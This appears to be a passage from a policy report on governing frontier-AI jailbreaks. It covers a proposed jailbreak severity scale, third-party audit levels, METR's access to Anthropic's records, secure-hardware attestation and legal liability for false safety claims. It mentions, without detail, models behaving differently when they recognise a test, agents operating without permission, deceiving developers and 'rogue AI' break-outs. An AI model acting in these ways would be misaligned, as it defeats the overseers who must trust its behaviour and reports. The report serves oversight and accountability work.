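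Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. He added that, in the meantime, companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order's route, which is supposed to be voluntary.

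Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a separate, government-run process. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to compare the latest attacks and defences. When someone reports a jailbreak, the two agencies would reproduce it, try variants, test it on other companies' models and decide how dangerous it is before the government chooses a response. They would also authorise public disclosure in a form that did not help attackers.

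Such a process would have filled the most obvious gap in June. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already checked other models for the capability in Amazon's report, so a government team with the same report could probably have done a first comparison within a day or two. Testing variants and harder targets would have taken longer, and officials might still have wanted to restrict Fable 5 in the meantime. But they could have told Anthropic and Congress what they were looking for and what result would end the restriction.

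## Rating how serious a safeguard failure is

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed that someone had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious the failure was. The term "jailbroken" covers both a model that repeats an attack from a common tutorial and one that finds a new way into a power grid. Anthropic argued that without a shared measure of severity, developers don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act.

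Companies' own severity labels are little help. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every verified "high-severity" jailbreak from outside testing campaigns, and Anthropic later reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A legislator cannot tell from these labels whether the two companies would give the same failure the same rating. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains that when people report jailbreaks, developers contest the severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, so he knows these disputes well but is also a party to them.

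### Four criteria and five levels

Anthropic outlined a scale on 30 June and published a longer draft in early July. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The draft covers only hacking, so it could not rate the explosives information that GAO obtained. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
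|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
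| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using AI models. Capability gain is lower if a jailbroken model produces many false leads that only an expert could sort out.

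Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level on what Anthropic calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

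Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even through a narrow or unreliable technique, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

The planned response is much less developed than the scoring. Anthropic's June promise of immediate mitigations covers only the most severe class, and the company's example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. But the four criteria don't include whether anyone is using the jailbreak, and the shared prompt in Mitchell's example is rated CJS-4 even though no attack has happened. Anthropic should say whether that prompt would get the same immediate response.

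The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since sponsored the scale. In November it proposed a rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum's *Publications* page lists OpenAI and Meta as members, neither of which Anthropic had named among its partners in June. Companies that help draft a scale do not necessarily use it. Anthropic has used the "critical" label in a system card, but its posts on the framework name no other company or government agency that has adopted it.

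### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

The scores below are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor the government published them. For simplicity, they are based on the assumption that every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The officials' column shows the scores if their most serious allegations are true, including the report, repeated by CNAS, that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

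| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models matched the results | 4: the full hacking abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | 1: several flaws, but similar tasks | 4: a wide range of attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2: several manual steps | 2: no public evidence for a different score |
| Discoverability | 1: found by specialists and reported privately | 3: found by several companies within days |
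| Result | CJS-0, because scoring stops | 13 out of 16 |

The difference between the two ratings depends on capability gain. If Anthropic accepted everything the officials said about breadth and discoverability, its rating would still be CJS-0, because a capability gain of zero cancels the other nine points. If it accepted only what they said about capability gain, its total would rise to 8. The officials and the company could therefore have set aside most of their dispute and tested whether the technique let Fable 5 do anything that other available models could not.

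Anthropic's rating of zero is defensible, but it does not follow automatically. Anthropic's draft sorts hacking requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and puts finding vulnerabilities in the low-risk category when other models can find them too. Writing exploits is in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block, and in Amazon's report the model wrote one. Under these categories, a safeguard against a high-risk activity had failed, but the failure rates zero when measured by capability gain because all eight other models that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

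If an assessor decided that the technique saved an attacker a little time and scored the capability gain at 1 instead of 0, the total based on Anthropic's account would be 5. No other one-point difference on the scale changes the result as much, and the developer has an obvious interest in which score the assessor gives.

A total can also hide the kind of problem. A prompt that gives only slight help, but that works immediately on many tasks and that everyone can find, would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 13, the same as the officials' version of the Amazon finding. The equal scores make some sense if each point multiplies the danger by a constant factor, because adding points is then the same as multiplying the factors, and slight help for many people may do as much harm as expert help for a few. But the two cases need different responses, so officials should ask for all four scores, with the date.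 The date matters because a confidential technique can go from the bottom of the discoverability scale to the top on the day somebody posts it online.

### What software security learned from its own scores

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that CVSS gave vendors, security teams and regulators a common language but became harmful when organisations used it to decide what to repair first. It cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A severity score describes what a flaw could do, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed to the public.

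Defenders have since built separate tools for those questions. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. Another method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, leads the user to a decision about what to do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adopted it in a directive that ended the use of CVSS scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines.

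The same separation would help with jailbreaks. A technique that worked equally well on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could get the same score on both, but it would be far more urgent on Fable 5, which anyone can buy. Resilient Cyber makes a similar comparison between a customer-service chatbot and a model that can change a company's working systems on its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have decided whether to withdraw Fable 5 from a score of 13 alone. He would also have needed to know how soon Anthropic could block the technique, whether attackers had it, and what defenders would lose if the model were withdrawn.

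CNAS lists possible responses, roughly from least to most severe: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and ending public access. The government could also protect the likely targets, which would help even if the same capability soon appeared in another model. But CNAS does not say which rating should lead to which response, so officials would still have to improvise when choosing one.

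Predicting which jailbreaks attackers will use would be harder than predicting which software flaws they will exploit. Many security companies can observe attacks on software, but most attempts to jailbreak a hosted model are visible only in its developer's logs.

### Developers grading their own failures

Resilient Cyber's main concern is that the companies whose models the scale rates would also own and maintain it. It would prefer that the scale merge with work at an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but so are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies, which makes a merger more plausible than it may sound.

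Letting developers grade their own safeguard failures is most dangerous for capability gain, because the developer chooses which other models to compare with its own. In June Anthropic picked the comparison models and tested them only on the flaws described in Amazon's report. A different laboratory could have added harder tasks and found a capability gap. The rule that assessors can only raise a provisional level doesn't help if the provisional level is wrong.

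CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency rate severity, using slightly different criteria. It replaces ease of weaponisation with "depth", which separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself. That distinction would have been useful for Fable 5, because UK AISI's testers got single answers within hours but needed days to get through several steps of an attack. Government graders would have interests too, since a low score in June would have embarrassed the administration.

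An independent body with access to the full report could produce a second score, and both scores could be published without disclosing the technique. If the two differed by more than a point on any criterion, a committee would know to ask about it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes taking the grading away from companies, but the grades would apply to models instead of jailbreaks. Within six months, federal agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. Officials would still need a way to judge how serious a failure was when one occurred.

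### A baseline that rises

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something new, but doing so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

That is sensible for Log4Shell, which defenders have had years to patch. It is more troubling when the baseline rises because another company has released a dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. It may also become common among criminals, and a jailbreak that unlocked it would then score zero even though it could do no less damage than before.

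The developer with the weakest safeguards could lower the standard that assessors apply to every developer. In July, FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, whereas breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If assessors count a jailbroken Grok as an "existing tool", Grok's weak safeguards will lower the severity rating of similar failures in Claude.

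The moving baseline is still the right one for a decision about one product, because withdrawing Fable 5 achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it is misleading for judging whether the industry as a whole is becoming more dangerous. Assessors could add a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in June 2026. A growing gap between the two scores would show legislators how much danger the industry had come to treat as normal.

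### Several minor jailbreaks together

An attack on a company's network usually takes several steps. If an attacker has a different narrow jailbreak for each step, each jailbreak could score low on breadth even though together they cover the whole attack. Similarly, in CAISI's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, two flaws that looked useless separately became serious when combined with a third technique.

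Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's severity level when it can be combined with other unrepaired findings. But someone has to notice the combination, and Anthropic has promised to notify the government only of "significant" jailbreaks, so the minor ones that might combine would stay on its own list. No single company would see a combination that used Claude for one step and Gemini for the next. CNAS's proposal would handle this better because its two agencies would receive reports on every developer's models and test each technique across them.

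### Grading against a demand for no jailbreaks

Instead of grading failures by severity, policymakers can treat any jailbreak as a failure and require the developer to fix it or withdraw the model. According to David Sacks, the administration took roughly this position in June.

A rule of no jailbreaks appeals most where a single success could be catastrophic. A graded response starts only after someone has found the jailbreak, reported it and confirmed its severity. Software makers can often repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. The rule is also easy to enforce, since one jailbreak is enough to show a violation and the company cannot argue for a lower severity level. It also gives developers a strong reason to spend more on safeguards, and UK AISI thinks this spending explains most of the difference between companies.

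The rule is impossible to meet if taken literally. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't cover how hard the successful prompts are to find or how much harm they do, so developers can sometimes meet a narrower rule, such as no universal jailbreak within a set amount of expert testing. CNAS reports that, in results from January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. By the arithmetic used earlier for the bug bounty, this is consistent with one universal jailbreak about every 570 hours, so even the narrower rule would leave some jailbreaks for attackers to find.

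The better argument for grading failures is that it preserves the incentive to look for them. If every jailbreak could take a product off the market, a company would be foolish to pay outsiders to find them, and any researcher who found one could threaten the company's revenue. Anthropic opened a new programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks when the model returned, which it could hardly have done under a rule that punished it for each valid report. Grading also lets a developer fix a small fault without cutting off the hospitals and software companies that use the model for defence.

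However, grading can make lesser failures seem too acceptable. A company could leave dozens of CJS-1 jailbreaks open for months and truthfully tell a committee that it had no critical ones. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up of defences that at least one major developer already uses, so it would not require perfection. Congress could combine such a standard with grading and keep an absolute rule for the top level. A developer that could not block a confirmed CJS-4 jailbreak within a fixed number of hours would have to suspend the affected capability until it could. Someone other than the developer would have to confirm the level for that rule to work.

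## Audits with access to company records

In a third-party audit, an independent body checks a developer's claims against its internal records, its systems and interviews with staff. Red teaming can show legislators what a safeguard lets through, but not whether the company's account of its own testing, monitoring and decisions is accurate, because the evidence for that is inside the company.

In June 2026, Anthropic claimed that a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A red team would test this by making new attempts and counting how many got through. An auditor would ask for the log of Anthropic's own attempts, count them, check whether anyone had left out unfavourable runs, and confirm that the tested classifier was the one now screening customers' requests. The auditor could also check claims about monitoring that nobody can test by typing prompts, such as a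 claim that staff review every flagged account within a day.

Auditors may confirm that a company ran a test exactly as described but fail to notice that the test was too easy. Attackers would not make that mistake, so an audit of misuse safeguards also needs some red-teaming.

### What auditors would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would cover four risks: misuse, unintended behaviour by the models, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for testing groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that could expect to do more auditing if companies adopted the plan.

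For misuse safeguards, auditors would query several versions of a model with the classifiers on and off. They would read incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview the staff responsible. At higher levels they would also see how the company divides its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained computing could reveal a model the company had not mentioned.

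Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The auditors may have looked at the best-protected model while customers were still using an older one, as with the models in CivAI's app. The company may have relaxed a filter since the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them once a customer uses it in an agent that carries out long series of actions. A company can also protect its public product well but its model files badly, so that a thief could get the model without the classifiers.

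The paper proposes that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding about Fable 5's classifiers from early June 2026 would have lapsed by 1 July, when the model returned with a new classifier.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditors have to take on trust. It describes its cost figures as loose estimates.

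| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of test logs, decision records, interviews, some access to the model's internals | Problems in systems they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
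| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A high assurance level means the auditors are confident in their conclusion, which could be that the safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" has therefore not said whether its safeguards did well.

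At AAL-1, a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditors might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-2 is the lowest level that would be much help to an official who doubts a company's published figures, because it is the first at which auditors could expect to catch a company that reports only its favourable results.

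Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

### What companies do and what they have promised

No audits in the paper's full sense existed in December 2025. Most outside testers had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more access worked under confidential contracts that let the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Published reports often left out the testers' methods and sometimes their names. Testers mostly measured what models could do, and comparatively few assessed the safeguards.

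The paper counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1. METR checked Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Like most of METR's work, the review concerned what a model might do by itself rather than how a criminal might use it.

Auditors also need definite commitments to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found few such commitments in 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

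Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall was therefore not due to unsolved technical problems. The median was 21% for risk treatment, which includes misuse safeguards and checks that those safeguards keep working.

The study found that independent oversight of safety decisions was largely absent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so an outside auditor would probably find no earlier checks to build on. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an auditor could not find that a company had broken them. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

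The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also involve subjective judgement, and a young industry might be expected to score badly by the standards of nuclear power. But the low scores show that these documents contain little that an auditor could use.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can verify or refute (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). This is less of a problem for misuse safeguards. A statement such as "Our classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases" is already close to a claim that an auditor could check.

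### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Between August and October 2026, METR used access to Anthropic's internal records to examine how fast the company was improving its models and how much of the speed came from AI doing the research. The findings show what auditors can learn from internal data and how much of it they can share, though the findings are not evidence about misuse safeguards, such as how well Claude resists jailbreaks.

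METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal measurements of its training runs, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

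METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

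In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public statement that the factor was less than two was defensible, since the figure was 1.97, but many readers would probably have taken it to mean well below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No red team could have discovered this problem, because it was in the wording of the report.

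An earlier review caught a plainer error in a February 2026 report by Anthropic, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much anyway. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because its own tests and other evidence from after the model's release supported it. Legislators who hear that an auditor agreed with a company should ask whether it accepted the company's evidence or only the conclusion.

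The public could not check most of METR's reasoning in November. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

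The remaining evidence was mainly an analysis of benchmark scores, which outsiders can interpret in more than one way. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR had seen further evidence that supported its estimate of about two, but its readers had to trust its judgement of that evidence.

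Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since anyone worried about an AI race should not want one company's methods to speed up the others. But the same reason would justify removing almost any good evidence about research speed. METR handled this well by publishing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A committee could read it in closed session without helping Anthropic's competitors.

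An audit of misuse safeguards should need fewer redactions. Auditors could publish the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the time between an alert and a ban without describing any attack, and these figures would be of little use to a rival.

METR's access had other limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models. The assessment resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and interviews, but METR could not rerun Anthropic's tests on those models and had to accept the scores Anthropic supplied. METR's review of the August report came out almost four months after the date of the models it covered. If a developer updates a safeguard every few weeks, a review published that late would cover an outdated version.

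### Proof from secure hardware

Developers are reluctant to hand over their models, and auditors don't want developers to see test questions in advance. Secure hardware could keep both the models and the questions private. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, and attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of what it ran.

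In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of its model, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and gives it to the auditors. Changing a single number in the model produces a different hash. The auditors do the same with their test.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditors load the encrypted test and a fresh random number.
3. The hardware decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and computes the hashes of what it ran. It then signs a statement containing the hashes, the result and the random number, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
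4. The auditors check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hashes with those from the first step. The random number shows that the developer is not reusing an old statement.

If everything matches, the auditors know that this model got this result on this test, though they never saw the model and the developer never saw the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this kind of audit using secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips and software from the non-profit OpenMined. So far the trials have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

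The proof does not show which model customers are using. The company's public servers would also have to produce matching statements to establish that. The hash must also cover the classifiers and standing instructions, or the result will apply only to the model without them. A hash cannot cover human work, such as reviewing suspicious accounts.

A developer could also run a test many times and show only the best result. If a weak safeguard passes the test 10% of the time, a developer that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one pass, and that pass would have a genuine signature. Auditors can prevent this by starting the runs themselves or by having the hardware number each run.

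Even if the test was run honestly, it may have been too easy, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. The auditors must also trust the chip. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-4 take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

Unlike auditors, many people who find weaknesses have no contract with the developer. A researcher who attacks a chatbot without permission may break the company's terms of use and risk a ban or a lawsuit. A 2025 report on frontier AI policy, commissioned by California's governor, urged legal protection for independent researchers.

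Under a safe harbour, people who follow certain rules know in advance that nobody will punish them for their work. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the researchers follow established good practice. They also want victims to have someone to hold responsible if the research causes harm.

A criminal caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be a researcher, so a law could require researchers to report a dangerous finding privately first, attack no real targets and keep harmful material no longer than necessary. Developers would still need to be able to block a suspicious account while they checked who was behind it.

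Companies already invite some of this work, as Anthropic does with its programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks. But a company can change or withdraw its permission, and the researchers who most need protection are those whose findings embarrass it. Reuters' reporters retested Grok without an invitation after xAI announced a fix, and their results were more informative than the announcement.

A safe harbour would give officials a way to check auditors' work, because outside researchers could attack a safeguard that an audit had just approved. It would not give anyone access to company records.

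### Who pays, and who keeps the secrets

A million dollars is a small expense for the largest developers, but it could strain a small one. If only some companies pay for audits, careful developers bear a cost that careless ones avoid, which is an argument for requiring audits of all frontier developers.

A shortage of qualified people may limit these audits more than a shortage of money. METR's assessment took a small team about 27 person-weeks and answered one question about one company. Repeating it for all 12 developers in the framework study would take about 330 person-weeks. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while many questions remain about the field's science and independence.

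Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to show what can go wrong in financial auditing when the audited companies pay and a few large clients provide most of an auditor's revenue. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a supervisory body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation.

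Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team access much like an employee's, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

An auditor that charges no fee can still depend on the company it audits. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Earlier in 2026, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. Any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good working relationships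 influenced METR's decisions. METR objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

METR stands by its conclusions, but its unusually frank account suggests that officials should ask about more than the auditor's fee. An auditor that the developer pays but cannot dismiss or censor may be more independent than an unpaid one that loses access after a harsh report. The participating companies had no right to approve METR's public report on the pilot, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

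Audits also create new places for secrets to leak from. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

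An auditor with several clients is an especially attractive target because one break-in could expose every client's records. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the most sensitive records on their own premises and showing them to only part of the audit team, as companies do when they examine each other's books before a merger. But a developer that supplies the office and the laptops may be able to watch the auditors work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it does not learn which tests to prepare for.

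## Legal consequences when an assurance proves false

Suppose a developer tells House committee staff that "our model reliably refuses to help plan attacks" and puts the same sentence on its website. A month later, investigators with an ordinary account get the same version of the model to produce a viable plan for a bombing. Whether anyone can penalise the company depends mostly on where it made the statement, what kind of attack the model helped with and what the company's own tests had shown by then.

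| Law | Who can act | What they must prove | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
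| EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, such as a misleading answer to a formal request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer protection (Florida's law) | State attorney general | A statement likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | $10,000 per wilful violation | Florida and other states are suing OpenAI |
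| Securities fraud | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors | A material falsehood told to investors, knowingly or recklessly | Damages, fines and prison | SEC penalties in 2024 over claims about using AI |
| False statements to Congress | Justice Department | A deliberate, material falsehood in a committee's investigation or review | Five years in prison and a fine | Past cases concern simpler facts |

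### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it.

That seems to fit the hypothetical assurance, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

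A chatbot that helps someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives does none of these things, no matter how many people the bomb might kill. The developer's statement would be false, but it probably wouldn't be a false statement about catastrophic risk as California defines it. GAO's two scenarios, an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason.

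If the investigators had instead obtained a plan for a chemical attack, the company could still point out that the law excludes information already public "in a substantially similar form" outside AI models. GAO said that the information in its own results was not new and that the chatbots had helped by assembling it. A developer would stress the first point, and the attorney general would reply that scattered facts are not similar in form to a finished plan.

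The ban also doesn't cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing would have a good defence, but one whose own red team had obtained such a plan a week before the briefing would have almost none. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. The burden of proof could decide a close case because the company holds the evidence.

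The attorney general may find it easier to prove that a company violated its own safety framework than that it made a false statement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and comply with it, and the good-faith exception covers only statements, not failures to comply. If a company committed in its framework not to release a model until its chemical-weapons safeguards had withstood 100 hours of expert attack, then released one after 40 hours, the state would not have to prove that anyone had lied. The penalties apply only to these large developers, although the ban on false statements covers smaller ones too.

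In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune reported. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, rather than to prevent misuse. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

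OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but a company that explains an ambiguous rule on the day it releases a model can choose the reading that the model satisfies. The Midas Project could not take the question to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The California State Assembly reports that an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. This requirement would have followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended ways to verify companies' safety claims independently as part of a "trust but verify" approach. The final Act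 requires developers to say how they use third parties, but doesn't require an audit.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But most categories of incident require a death, an injury, or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a test in which a model produces a plan for a bombing does not count as an incident.

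The July break-outs exposed the same limit. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Act did not cover OpenAI's, and that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. One of the Act's categories covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour and applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

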